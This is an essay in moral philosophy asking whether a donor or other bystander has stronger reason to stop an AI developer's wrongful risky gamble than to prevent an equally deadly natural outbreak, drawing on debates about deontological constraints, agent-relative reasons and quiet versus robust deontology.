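# Do bystanders have stronger reason to prevent wrongful AI risk than equal natural harms?

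## What exactly is being compared, and what would count as a stronger reason?

Many people believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the companies building it are wronging the public by exposing people to that danger without their consent. A natural pandemic also puts people in danger, but it wrongs nobody. Moral philosophers rarely discuss what this difference means for bystanders, and those who do disagree. Some hold that a bystander who can prevent either a wrong or an equally harmful misfortune has more reason to prevent the wrong, while others hold that only the harm should count.

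Suppose a donor has enough money for one of two projects. The AI project would stop a developer from taking a gamble that has a one per cent chance of killing 100,000 people. The disease project would prevent an outbreak of a natural disease that also has a one per cent chance of killing 100,000 people. Each threat therefore carries 1,000 expected deaths. The projects cost the same and are equally likely to work, and the people they protect are alike in age, health and anything else that might matter. Assume for now that taking the gamble would be wrong and that the public would lose nothing if it were stopped. A real developer would point to the medicines or economic growth that its system might bring, and if stopping the gamble meant losing those, the two projects would no longer be equal.

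The donor example has the same structure as a case that Segev's *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?* calls Wrongdoing/Misfortune. In that case, someone can either stop one person from unjustifiably inflicting a serious injury on another, or save a third person from an equally serious injury that nobody's action would cause. The donor example involves a risk of harm instead of a certain harm.

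Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a classic pair from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's conduct no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that this inference assumes moral factors add up, so that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every pair of cases. Factors might instead multiply, or matter only in some settings. Likewise, even if wrongness makes no difference to the donor's choice, it could still make a difference elsewhere.

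### Bystanders and their reasons

A bystander is someone who could help to prevent a risk but neither imposes it nor is specially responsible for it. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, contrasted the driver of a runaway trolley, whom the company has made responsible for the safety of anyone the trolley might hit, with a passer-by near a switch, "a private person who just happens to be there". The donor is a bystander, as are most researchers and citizens, but the developer and an official whose job is to inspect the developer's work are not.

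A reason, as used here, is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A pro tanto reason has some weight, but other reasons can outweigh it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. To ask whether the donor has stronger reason to fund the AI project is to ask whether anything is left on the AI side once the 1,000 expected deaths on each side cancel out. That would be an extra reason, meaning a reason to prevent a wrong beyond the reason to prevent the harm it would cause. An extra reason of any size would break an exact tie. It is a further question how many more lives the disease project would have to save before the donor should fund it instead.

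An extra reason could also exist without creating a duty. Segev notes that a reason to prevent wrongdoing need not be decisive, and that even a decisive one might only make prevention commendable, for instance when prevention would require a large sacrifice. The "weight" of reasons is also a loose metaphor, because reasons do not always add up and some may not be comparable at all.

The donor has to choose without knowing how either danger would turn out. Each disaster has a one per cent chance of happening, so most likely neither project will save anybody. Philosophers distinguish between what a person ought to do given all the facts and what she ought to do given the facts she knows. This comparison is based on what the donor can know, so it uses expected deaths.

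Doing harm means bringing it about, and allowing harm means failing to prevent it. This distinction is easily confused with others, such as whether a person intended the harm or made it certain rather than probable. Someone who slips small doses of poison into her victim's meals kills the victim if the victim dies, even if there was a 20 per cent chance that the poison would not work. So taking a risk that results in harm can count as doing harm, even though the harm was never certain. Whichever project the donor turns down, the donor does no harm but allows the deaths that the project would have prevented.

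### Constraints and optimific wrongs

A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, even when doing so would do more good. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) exclude restrictions that stem from special relationships, such as those between parents and children. Deontologists accept constraints but disagree about how strict they are. Some think it is always wrong to intentionally kill an innocent person, while others would allow it to avoid a catastrophe. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, do not accept constraints as basic moral rules.

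The standard illustration is Footbridge. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. You are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five. Thomson reported that everyone she had asked thought it impermissible to push him. A later web survey, cited in Mogensen's *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2015), found that 11 per cent of participants thought it permissible. Thomson's explanation was that toppling a person off a bridge infringes a stringent right of his. A bystander who throws a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one saves the same number of lives, but does not use means that infringe anyone's rights.

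If the majority is correct, pushing the man is an optimific wrong, an act that is wrong even though it has the best available outcome. Cases like this matter because preventing the wrong leads to more harm. Segev imagines an onlooker who can offer the would-be pusher a drink that puts him to sleep. If she does, one man lives and five die. The balance of harm counts against intervening, so if she should still intervene, the reason must be something other than the number of deaths. The donor example isolates wrongness differently, by making the harm equal on both sides of the comparison.

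Whether a wrongful act gives everyone a reason to stop it depends on the kind of reason the wrong involves. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, such as a reason that I not kill. An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone shares, such as a reason that there be fewer killings. In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) contrasts the rule "Each agent must not kill innocent people" with the rule "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people". The first rule gives Alfred the aim that Alfred does not kill and Sita the aim that Sita does not kill. The second gives them the same aim, and it would require Sita to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to stop Alfred from killing two.

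Hammerton also amends a formal test from earlier work by McNaughton and Rawling, in which each rule is rewritten to begin "for every agent x, x must ensure that". A rule is agent-relative if x has to appear again in the rest of the sentence, as in "x does not kill innocent people", and agent-neutral if x need not, as in "nobody kills innocent people".

Everyday reasons divide in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of phoning a friend because the call will make her happy. If what matters is that somebody will be happy, then anyone who can bring that about has the same reason. If what matters is that she is the caller's friend, a stranger may have no such reason. Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms, held that an agent-relative reason can be a reason for other people too, but need not be.

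Showing that the gamble is wrong therefore does not by itself show that the donor has stronger reason to prevent it. Suppose the developer would violate a constraint against gambling with other people's lives. If that constraint is agent-relative, the donor complies with it by not gambling with anyone's life, whichever project they fund. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), an agent-relative obligation "does not necessarily give anyone else a reason to support that action".

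### Preventing a wrong, limiting its harm and compensating its victims

The AI project stops the gamble before the developer takes it. Donors can also pay to limit the damage from a gamble already taken, or to compensate its victims. People might describe all of these as work on AI risk, but only stopping the gamble prevents a wrongful act. A donor who stockpiles vaccines, in case someone uses a released AI system to design a pathogen, may save as many lives as one who stops the gamble, but does not prevent the wrong. A compensation fund prevents neither the wrong nor the original harm. It also raises the question of who ought to pay, which a natural disease does not raise in the same way.

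Segev distinguishes preventing a wrongful act from relieving a bad situation that someone wrongfully caused. In his case Tracks, a man is on the rails in front of a trolley, either because he fell or because a wrongdoer pushed him some time ago. Nobody can now prevent the push, and Segev sees no reason to treat the two versions differently. Someone could agree with him and still think an onlooker has a special reason to prevent a push that has not happened yet.

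The line between a past wrong and a present one can be hard to draw. Segev describes a rescuer who cannot tell whether a push has just ended or is still under way, and he finds it far from obvious that the answer should matter to the rescue. AI development raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer may train a model, use it internally, release it and then keep it running for months. A campaign to shut the model down after release still prevents a wrongful act if keeping it running is a further wrong, but it only limits the harm if the wrong was complete as soon as the developer exposed the public to the risk.

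### Where an extra reason could come from

The stronger reason might come from the badness of wrongdoing itself. On this view, it is worse for a developer's gamble to kill people than for a disease to kill them, even though the victims lose the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a "utilitarianism of rights", a label it traces to Robert Nozick, on which the non-violation of rights is part of the good that everyone should promote. Such a reason would be agent-neutral, so it would apply to the donor as much as to anyone. Segev considers, but doubts, a variant on which we should care about the wrongdoer's moral record. The donor would then have a reason to stop the developer partly for the developer's own sake.

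The extra reason could instead come from the victims' rights. A right not to be killed is primarily a claim against would-be killers, but it might also include a claim on other people for protection from them. In that case, the donor owes the people endangered by the gamble something she does not owe the people endangered by the disease. Segev worries that appealing to victims' rights may only redescribe the problem. Even if a person may defend himself against a wrong, it does not follow that a stranger must defend him. The sick also seem to have a claim to help, so a defender of this view would need to explain why a claim to protection from wrongdoers is stronger.

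A natural duty of justice is another candidate. Everyone has this duty to support just arrangements and help end injustice, even without having made a promise or taken on a special role. If it is unjust for a company to have the power to risk the public's lives, citizens might have a duty to resist that power, which they would not have if the threat were a pathogen. Disease can also involve injustice, for example when poor people cannot get treatment, but the donor example excludes this by describing the outbreak as purely natural.

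Preventing wrongs also has useful side effects. Stopping one developer may deter others. Segev points out that crime tends to cause more anxiety than misfortune does, so preventing it may spare people some fear. These can be excellent reasons for the donor, but they are instrumental, because they depend on other good results of preventing the wrong. If stopping the gamble would also deter a rival from taking an equally dangerous one, the AI project would prevent 2,000 expected deaths, and that number alone would make it the better choice.

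We can filter out deterrence and public anxiety by imagining that the donor stops the gamble and nobody else ever learns of it. Rivals can't be deterred by an intervention they never hear about, but the badness of wrongdoing, the victims' right to protection and duties of justice could all still give the donor a reason to prevent the wrong for its own sake.

### Two questions to keep apart

The argument for favouring the AI project needs two premises: that the wrongness of an act adds weight to a bystander's reasons for preventing it, and that AI risk is wrongful in the way this requires. Someone could accept either premise without the other. A philosopher might think that wrongness always adds weight but deny that a careful developer wrongs anyone. A critic of the AI industry might be certain that developers act wrongly but still think that the donor should just save as many lives as possible.

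The donor example assumes that the gamble is wrong, which is less clear for actual AI development. The gamble may succeed, and then nobody is harmed. A catastrophe might result from an AI system's own behaviour, which the developer neither intended nor specifically foresaw. Developers can also reply that a competitor would build the same system anyway.

How much these complications matter depends partly on where the extra reason comes from. If wrongdoing is bad in itself, any wrong might provide that reason, perhaps even a reckless gamble that harms no one. If the reason rests on a right to protection, the gamble would have to violate somebody's right. If it rests on justice, a single developer's conduct may matter less than the arrangements that let a few companies decide how much risk everyone else bears.

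## Does a rule against wronging people give bystanders any reason to stop others from breaking it?

Deontologists generally hold that nobody may kill an innocent person, even to stop others from committing several killings, and many philosophers find this puzzling. The usual explanation is that such a rule governs each person's own conduct, but that makes it unclear why someone else's violation should concern a bystander such as the donor.

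### The paradox of side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called constraints "side constraints" because they restrict what people may do in pursuit of their goals and are not goals themselves. He raised a puzzle about any such constraint, C: "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" If rights violations are so bad, it seems a person should commit one whenever doing so would prevent five others.

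Scheffler (1982) built a schematic case around this question in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. A1 can harm an innocent person, P1. If she does not, five other people, A2 to A6, will each inflict the same harm on someone equally innocent. A1 has no third option, and nothing else of moral importance depends on her choice. An absolutist would not let A1 harm P1 even to prevent a genocide, while a more moderate deontologist might allow it to prevent twenty violations but not three. But anyone who accepts constraints at all must say that in some case like this A1 has to let the greater number of violations happen.

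Nozick appealed to Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, so others may not sacrifice them for some further goal without their consent. Scheffler took this to mean that using a person as a means is bad, and he replied that its badness cannot explain the constraint, because the victims of A2 to A6 are just as inviolable as P1 and five violations are at least as bad as one. Locating the badness in the agent, or in the relationship between agent and victim, doesn't help, because if A1 stands back, five agents will do something terrible and five relationships will suffer the same damage.

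Scheffler concluded that the badness of violations cannot justify constraints. He left open whether something else could, though he found it surprisingly hard to identify anything better. If violating a constraint were wrong because violations are bad events, everyone who could prevent one would have a reason to do so. A deontologist who justifies constraints in some other way has to say separately whether violations are also bad and whether other people have reason to prevent them.

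### What the standard answer leaves open

The standard answer to Nozick is that constraints are agent-relative. A1 must avoid violating anyone, rather than minimize the total number of violations. In an example from Bruns (2021), *The Paradox of Deontology*, you should not murder your rich uncle and give his millions to charity, even if James will otherwise murder both of his uncles to raise the same amount. On this view, your own compliance with morality comes before preventing other people's violations. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, rejects a deeper assumption behind the puzzle, that "the business of morality is to bring something about". If she is right, showing that five violations are a worse outcome than one does not settle what A1 may do.

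Bruns thinks the agent-relative answer deals with only half of the paradox. It explains how a person can rationally refuse to kill one to prevent two killings, since her aim was never to minimise killings, but not why her aim is morally appropriate when she could have prevented the greater harm. Someone who lets two people die to keep her own record clean can seem too concerned with herself.

However, Segev points out that the agent-relative answer is compatible with two views about other people's violations, such as James's murders. One is that nobody has a reason to prevent them just because they are violations. The other is that everyone has such a reason, but A1's reason not to commit a violation herself outweighs it. We cannot tell from A1's case which view is correct, because she can prevent violations only by committing one. The donor can stop the developer's gamble without gambling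 with anybody's life, so if there is a reason to prevent violations, she can act on it without committing one herself.

The second view raises a problem for deontologists. If everyone has an extra reason to prevent violations, then A1 has that reason five times over. The weightier the reason is, the harder it is to explain why she must leave P1 alone. So a deontologist who gives the donor a weighty extra reason to stop the developer needs an even weightier constraint on A1.

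### Segev's puzzle

Segev starts from Footbridge and from Transplant, in which someone kills one person and distributes his organs to five others who would otherwise die. He thinks that, intuitively, an onlooker who can prevent either act with a sleeping drink should do so. He also thinks most people who believe in deontological wrongdoing would accept, in the abstract, that there is some reason to prevent it. He relies on his own sense of the cases and remarks by a few other philosophers, not a survey. If he is right about the intuition, the reason to prevent the wrongdoing must be strong enough to outweigh the extra deaths that preventing it would allow.

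This reason is easy to explain if an act is wrong because of its results, since the fact that someone will die counts both against killing him and in favour of stopping the killer. It is harder to explain if the act is wrong on other grounds. Segev looks for a similar link in three common accounts of why it is wrong to push the man off the bridge.

Suppose the push is wrong because it does harm. An onlooker who leaves the drink in her bag allows the harm but does not do it, so a constraint on doing harm does not cover her inaction. She might break the constraint by encouraging or helping the pusher, but not merely by failing to stop him.

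Perhaps the push is wrong because the pusher intends harm as a means of saving the five. The constraint against intending harm is usually read as forbidding only doing harm intentionally, so again the onlooker does not break it. A broader reading would also forbid intentionally allowing harm, and whether she breaks it would then depend on why she holds back. She intends the harm, and so acts wrongly, if she wants the man's body to stop the trolley, but not if she is just too lazy to get up. Segev finds this odd because the benevolent onlooker would act wrongly and the indifferent one would not, while the intuition that she should step in doesn't seem to depend on her motives.

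The broader reading also forbids too much. In one version of Tracks, a man is already on the rails, and his body will stop the trolley before it reaches five people further along. Leaving him there to save the five does not seem to violate a constraint. Segev admits that intentionally allowing harm is sometimes wrong, as in Warren Quinn's case of a doctor who leaves one patient untreated in order to study the disease and save five others. But that is not enough to support a general rule against it.

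On the remaining account, the push is wrong because it uses the man as a means without his consent. If using someone requires doing something to him, the onlooker doesn't violate this constraint by failing to stop the push. If failing to save someone can also count as using him, she does violate it, but so does anyone who leaves the man in Tracks where he is. Segev also doubts that such a constraint would still be agent-relative, since it would apply to everyone who could prevent the push.

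In Footbridge, standard deontology even seems to make it wrong to use the drink. Most deontologists think people should bring about the better outcome when doing so requires no sacrifice and violates no constraint, and the onlooker can save a net four lives by doing nothing. A deontologist could refuse to count good results that come from a violation. Segev notes that this would remove an objection to stepping in without giving a reason to do so.

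The donor's problem is easier because the expected deaths on each side are equal, so she does not have to sacrifice a greater number to stop the gamble. But these accounts give her no reason to prefer the AI project either. The developer neither intends anyone's death nor needs it for its plans, so only a constraint on doing harm, extended to cover risks, applies easily to the gamble. The donor would not violate that constraint by funding the disease project.

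Intuitions about prevention are also less uniform than Footbridge suggests. In a case called Enemy, someone turns a trolley away from five people and towards one because he wants that one dead. Some deontologists think his motive makes the act wrong, yet the more common view seems to be that an onlooker has no reason to stop him. Segev cites Victor Tadros's view that there is a weak reason to have someone with better motives turn the trolley instead. Similarly, it seems unreasonable to let a third person be harmed to prevent a harmless lie. Wrongness as such may therefore give bystanders little reason to intervene. The wish to protect the man on the bridge could come from something more specific, such as what the pusher would be doing to him.

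### An aim that everyone shares

One solution to the puzzle is to make the rule agent-neutral, so that everyone should minimise violations, whoever commits them. Segev calls this solution radical because most deontologists think constraints are agent-relative. A rule that only required people to minimise violations would also require A1 to harm P1, so it would abolish the constraint it was meant to extend.

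Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, tries to avoid that result. In his example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third, and a bystander is watching. Dougherty thinks a deontologist can say that the bystander should oppose your killing the third stranger, and should stop you if she can, even though more people will then die. He proposes that everyone should ensure that nobody kills to prevent other people's killings. You and the bystander would then "share a moral vision". The principle would also answer the complaint that deontologists care too much about keeping their own hands clean, since your objection to the killing would be the same as everyone else's.

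Dougherty's principle would not cover most AI projects that are dangerous, because it concerns only killings meant to prevent other killings. He offers a more general form, under which everyone should ensure that nobody does one kind of act to prevent a group of other people from doing some kind of act. That could apply to a developer who gambles with the public's lives to keep more reckless rivals from doing the same. It would have to be broader still to cover a developer who gambles for profit.

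Hammerton objects that the principle depends on an ambiguity in the word "ensure". If it means "guarantee", the principle requires the impossible, since no one can prevent every such killing. If it means "promote", everyone has the same aim, but the constraint disappears. Suppose Tom and Mary are each about to kill one person to prevent more killings, and seeing you do the same would horrify them both into giving up their plans. A rule to minimise such killings would then require you to kill.

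Finally, "ensure" might mean "honour", or respect the value of not killing in everything you do. This would forbid you to kill in front of Tom and Mary. But you would have an aim about your own conduct and Mary would have one about hers, so the requirement would still be agent-relative. It is also unclear whether a bystander who neither encourages nor discourages a killing has failed to honour the value.

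Hammerton then argues that no rule could do what Dougherty wants. By his definition, a deontological constraint forbids some type of act, T, even when doing T is the only way to prevent more acts of type T. The definition also requires that this situation be possible. Otherwise, the utilitarian rule "do not fail to maximise pleasure" would count as a constraint, even though no one could ever have to break it to prevent others from breaking it, because a person who caused others to maximise pleasure would be maximising it herself.

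Now suppose T is killing an innocent person. The situation is possible, since one killing can prevent several, but the rule gives each agent a separate aim, that she herself does not kill. To give everyone the same aim, T would have to be something like "failing to make it the case that no innocent person is killed". But if any innocent person is killed, everyone has failed equally, so nobody can fail in order to make others fail less often. Hammerton holds that any rule that gives everyone the same aim will have this problem, and he concludes that every deontological theory must be agent-relative.

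This is a strong objection to combining both tasks in one rule, but it does not show that bystanders lack a reason to intervene. Hammerton himself describes a theory with two rules. The first, which takes priority, requires each person to honour the value of not killing. The second requires everyone to promote that value whenever they can do so without causing or encouraging a killing. He sees nothing unusual in this, because most deontologists already accept some duties to promote good outcomes. The donor could follow both rules by paying to stop the gamble.

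The constraint against killing does not justify the second rule, which needs its own justification. If people want to minimise killings only because killings are deaths, they have the same reason to minimise deaths from disease, and the donor again has equal reason to fund either project. The second rule favours the AI project only if a killing is worse than an equally harmful death that nobody caused. Two people who accept the same constraint against killing could disagree about whether wrongdoing makes a death worse in this way.

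### What the victim can claim

Bystanders may seem more likely to have a reason to intervene if constraints are explained by something about the victim. If killing is wrong because of what victims are owed, perhaps bystanders owe them something too. Philosophers call such explanations victim-centred and distinguish them from agent-centred explanations, which appeal to something about the person who acts. A constraint on using people looks victim-centred, while a constraint on intending harm looks agent-centred because it concerns a state of mind.

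Segev's doubt that a victim's right of self-defence extends to strangers is strongest when resisting would kill more people than it saves. The man on the bridge might have special permission to avoid a great personal sacrifice, or we might merely excuse him for fighting back. Neither explanation gives an onlooker a reason to fight on his behalf. These doubts matter less for the donor, since stopping the gamble does not cause extra deaths. But she still needs a reason to think its potential victims have a stronger claim on her than the sick do.

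Frances Kamm developed the best-known victim-centred account, which she discusses in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (1992). On her view, constraints express people's inviolability, a status that, as Bruns explains it, they would lack if there were no constraints. This offers a reply to Scheffler. If morality permitted A1 to harm P1 to prevent five violations, then everyone, including the five she saved, would be the kind of being whom others may harm for that purpose. A2 to A6 act wrongly when they harm their victims, but they do not make the victims any less inviolable, because inviolability depends on what morality permits, not on what people do.

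The same feature means that inviolability gives bystanders little reason to stop others from wronging people. If the developer takes its gamble, the people it endangers keep their full moral status, so stopping the gamble does not preserve that status. Kamm seems to accept this, since she writes in a passage quoted by Hammerton that it is "not our duty to bring about the agent-neutral value" of inviolability, but only to respect the constraints that express it. The donor respects those constraints whichever project she funds.

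A person's moral importance may also depend on how much others must do to save her, which Bruns calls "saveability". A duty to protect victims seems to concern saveability more than inviolability. But people dying of a disease need saving too, and inviolability doesn't explain why the donor should do more to save people from a developer than from a virus.

Bruns builds on Kamm's idea to defend a version of deontology that he calls agent-neutral. Hammerton would object to the label, because he thinks Kamm confuses the form of a rule with its justification. The rule "Each agent must not kill innocent people" gives different people different aims, even if its justification lies entirely in the victims. I think Hammerton is right about the form, but the same justification could still support a second rule about protecting victims. A defender of that second rule would have to show why inviolable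 people have a special claim to be protected from violations, beyond their claim not to be violated.

### Stopping wrongdoers for their own sake

Segev doubts that we should stop wrongdoers to protect their moral records, partly because this reason doesn't fit his cases well. A bad act presumably counts less against someone who was not fully responsible for it, yet we would want the onlooker to stop the pusher even if somebody had coerced him into pushing. Putting the pusher to sleep also does little for his record, since he still meant to push.

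Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, defends a version that avoids both problems. She argues that committing a terrible act is bad for the person who commits it, whatever his state of mind. Unjustified attackers are therefore in need, and others can owe it to them to stop them. This holds for child soldiers and sleepwalkers as well as fully culpable attackers. Physically stopping them can help them because it keeps them from committing the act.

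The argument assumes that a person's wellbeing depends partly on being morally good. Brownlee borrows an example from Philippa Foot about Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered people for years, including their own children. Foot thought it would be wrong to say that people whose behaviour helped the Wests avoid detection had benefited them. Someone who thinks wellbeing is only a matter of getting what you want could disagree.

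Brownlee illustrates the duty with the case of Ali, who is suicidal and foresees that Bo will attack her. She could stop him without seriously injuring him, but she wants to die, so she doesn't. Brownlee thinks Ali wrongs Bo by letting him kill her, and that a third person who could easily have stopped him would wrong him too. Ali's wish to die removes one reason for stopping Bo, but others remain. He will probably go to prison if he kills her, and Brownlee counts this among the harms that Ali should have spared him. The case would test her view better if Bo were certain never to face punishment or feel remorse.

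She also argues that people have a pro tanto duty to stop an attacker for his own sake only if they can do it with non-debilitating force. If they would have to disable or kill him, they may do so partly for his sake, but they don't have to, because it would be too much to require someone to become a killer for her attacker's benefit.

Even if such a reason exists, it may be weak. Jeff McMahan, whom Brownlee is answering, accepts that preventing serious wrongdoing protects people from moral defilement and prevents an impersonally bad event, but he thinks other reasons easily outweigh these. In his example, you can either prevent one person from pushing another off a cliff, or prevent someone from accidentally walking off a cliff and also save a stranger's leg. He thinks it would be perverse to choose to prevent the push.

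Brownlee replies with a case in which you can prevent either the rape of an unconscious woman who will never find out about it, or the accidental loss of someone's leg. She is certain that you should prevent the rape, even though it harms nobody if harm requires conscious experience. She gives two possible reasons why the rape is bad, that it violates the victim's rights and that it defiles the rapist. The rights violation alone could explain the intuition, and many people would deny that someone must experience a harm for it to count. The case therefore gives some support to the idea that wrongs matter beyond the suffering they cause, but much less to the idea that we should prevent them for the wrongdoer's sake. Brownlee asks readers only to "call it a draw" with McMahan.

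Brownlee's argument would give the donor a reason to stop the developer even if the endangered public had no special claim to protection. But the strength of that reason depends partly on the number of wrongdoers, and a few executives could put the whole public at risk. Sparing them from moral defilement would add little to the reason to prevent 1,000 expected deaths, unless deadlier wrongs defile people more. Brownlee says that saving lives takes priority when large numbers are at stake, although she is inclined to think we still have more reason to prevent wrongful catastrophes than natural ones. She also restricts her argument about individuals to sudden attacks that require a forceful response, and does not extend it to cases such as a carer who slowly neglects a dependant. AI development may take years, so the argument may not cover it. But she also applies the argument to nations that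 wage unjust wars, because citizens have an interest in not becoming complicit in atrocities. A company's employees could have a similar interest.

### A constraint with or without an extra reason

Segev leaves deontologists with several options. They can insist that there is a reason to prevent wrongdoing even though no good theory supports it, or look for a better theory. They can deny that there is any such reason, even in Footbridge. Or they can give up deontology and say that all wrongs are wrong because of their consequences. This would easily explain why people should prevent wrongs, but it would help the donor only if a killing counts as a worse consequence than an equally harmful death from disease.

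Constraints against wronging people allow for bystanders to have an extra reason to prevent violations, but do not entail that they have one. Two deontologists can agree that the developer must not take the gamble and that A1 must not harm P1, yet consistently disagree about bystanders. One may think that everyone also has an extra reason to prevent violations when they can do so without committing one, while the other thinks that bystanders should care only about the harm.

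## Should bystanders at least hope that others respect constraints?

Suppose the onlooker in Footbridge is too far away to stop the pusher with a sleeping drink and can only watch. She can still hope that he pushes the man, so that one person dies instead of five, or hope that he holds back. What she should hope matters to the donor, because people usually have some reason to bring about what they have reason to want. If everyone should want others to respect constraints, even when more people die as a result, then the donor has a reason besides the deaths to object to the developer's gamble.

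### Setiya's claim

Kieran Setiya's *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) implies that a bystander should hope the agent respects the constraint. Setiya holds that, as a rule, if it would be wrong for you to harm one person for the sake of several more, "you should not want others to do so either". Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) explains why this departs from the orthodox view that constraints are agent-relative. If Setiya is right, the agent and every onlooker should have the same preference, which each can state without mentioning their own role.

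Chappell reports in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) that Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that you should perform an available act whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest, and that what you should prefer does not depend on any reference to you. Setiya concludes that if everyone should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents them, a consequentialist of this kind will not kill the one. Chappell rejects the definition, but he found Setiya's claim about what bystanders should prefer convincing as an account of commonsense morality.

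Ryan Cox and Matthew Hammerton reply in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) that Setiya's theory fails to capture some features of constraints. In a case they discuss, they think the agent's agent-neutral reason to prefer that she comply derives from her agent-relative reason to comply. They still find it highly plausible that, in the cases at issue, others should morally prefer an agent to do what she is required to do.

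This agreement matters more to the donor than the dispute does. On Setiya's account, she and the developer have the same reason to want the developer to hold back. If Cox and Hammerton are right, the constraint applies first to the developer, but the developer's duty can still give others a reason to prefer that it comply.

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore finds it deeply implausible that everyone should give priority to minimising violations committed in order to prevent other violations, a view he attributes to both Setiya and Dougherty. He notes that Setiya himself suggests each of us should prefer, other things being equal, that someone else break a promise rather than that we do, and this preference refers to the person who has it. Portmore also thinks the view is wrong about cases where someone could violate a constraint once to keep himself from violating it several times.

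### Quiet and robust deontology

In *Preference and Prevention* (*Free & Equal*, 2025), Chappell divides deontologists by what they think bystanders should want. Robust deontologists hold that everyone should generally oppose serious violations of constraints and prefer that the agent do something permissible instead, though Chappell allows exceptions, such as a bystander whose own child is one of the five in Footbridge. Quiet deontologists think that a constraint gives reasons only to the person who might violate it, and that everyone else should hope for the best outcome. A quiet deontologist watching Footbridge therefore hopes that the pusher goes ahead, even though she thinks he would be acting wrongly.

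Chappell, a consequentialist, thinks the quiet view is the less attractive of the two. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), he imagines an onlooker called Ard who so badly wants the five to live that he can't help shouting "Push!" The man he is shouting at tells Ard to do it himself. Ard refuses because killing is wrong. He admits it would be just as wrong for the other man, but says this is no concern of his. A second onlooker, Anders, tackles the would-be pusher to the ground. Chappell thinks both are misguided but Anders is more principled, since Ard seems to care more about his own moral purity than about the man on the bridge.

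The 2025 paper adds other arguments against the quiet view. If human dignity calls for respect, it is unclear why only the agent should respect it, while bystanders may hope that someone will treat a person as a mere means. The quiet view also implies that a fully informed agent could do exactly what morality requires while every impartial spectator rightly wished she had done something else. Quiet deontologists would then have reason to want other people not to follow deontology, much as an egoist has no reason to want others to be selfish.

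Some of Chappell's readers defended Ard's preference, though not his manners. One pointed out that preferring the lesser of two evils doesn't mean cheering for it. When someone rightly refuses to kill one person to prevent five murders, a quiet deontologist can be appalled at the five murderers and not at the refusal. Chappell accepted that quiet deontologists could say this, but wasn't sure it removed the awkwardness. Another reader drew a comparison with a bodyguard, who might reasonably regret having to protect his client from a small harm when he could have protected a stranger from a much greater one. Chappell replied that the bodyguard has a special obligation, which everyone agrees is agent-relative, and that constraints may be different.

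The quiet view still seems popular. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell reports that nearly every deontologist who gave him feedback on the paper, including every critical referee, ended up endorsing the quiet view. The exceptions were Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists obviously held the quiet view already. These readers had just seen an argument against the robust view, so they may not be typical, but their response suggests that many deontologists would rather give up the bystander's preference than defend it.

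Chappell thinks that what quiet deontologists hope others will do should change how they themselves behave. In Voting Footbridge, a robot will push the man if a majority vote of onlookers favors it. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the rest are quiet deontologists. Voting to push might make the deontologists complicit, but they have no reason to vote against it, because they want the robot to push. So they should abstain and let the utilitarian's vote decide. By the same reasoning, Chappell says, they should not obstruct policies they consider wrong but beneficial, such as a market in kidneys.

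Sinclair's reply to Mogensen, *Preventing Optimific Wrongings* (2016), disputes this kind of conclusion. Sinclair argues that in key cases the better outcome does not justify a bystander in letting the wrong happen, even when combined with the fact that prohibitions on allowing harm are weaker than prohibitions on doing it. If he is right, the quiet view is mistaken about what bystanders must do as well as about what they should hope for.

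### Four outcomes that do not fit together

Chappell argues mainly against the robust view, and he gives a simple version of the argument in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). In his example, five people are each about to murder a different victim, and someone he calls Protagonist may be able to save all five victims by killing a sixth person.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | The other five victims | Total deaths |
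|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | Die | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills a sixth person to save them | Survive | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills a sixth person to save them | Die anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills a sixth person for fun | Die | 6 |

A robust deontologist prefers Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five, because Protagonist acts wrongly only in the second. Chappell grants this for the sake of argument.

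Now suppose that Protagonist kills the sixth person anyway. Nothing can bring that victim back, but five more murders may or may not take place, and anyone should care a great deal about that. Chappell claims that since five murders are at stake, we should prefer One Killing to Prevent Five over Failed Prevention more strongly than we would normally prefer that one murder not happen.

Failed Prevention, in turn, is at least as good as Six Killings, because the same six people die in both, and in Failed Prevention the Protagonist was trying to save lives.

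On these preferences, Five Killings is better than One Killing to Prevent Five, which is better than Failed Prevention by more than the badness of one murder. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings. Five Killings must therefore be better than Six Killings by more than the badness of one murder. But the two differ only by one ordinary murder, so the robust deontologist has contradicted herself.

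The 2025 version of the argument starts from the weaker claim that bystanders are merely permitted to prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. It follows that they may prefer Five Killings to Six Killings by more than one murder, which is still impossible. So a deontologist can't avoid the problem by making the robust preference optional.

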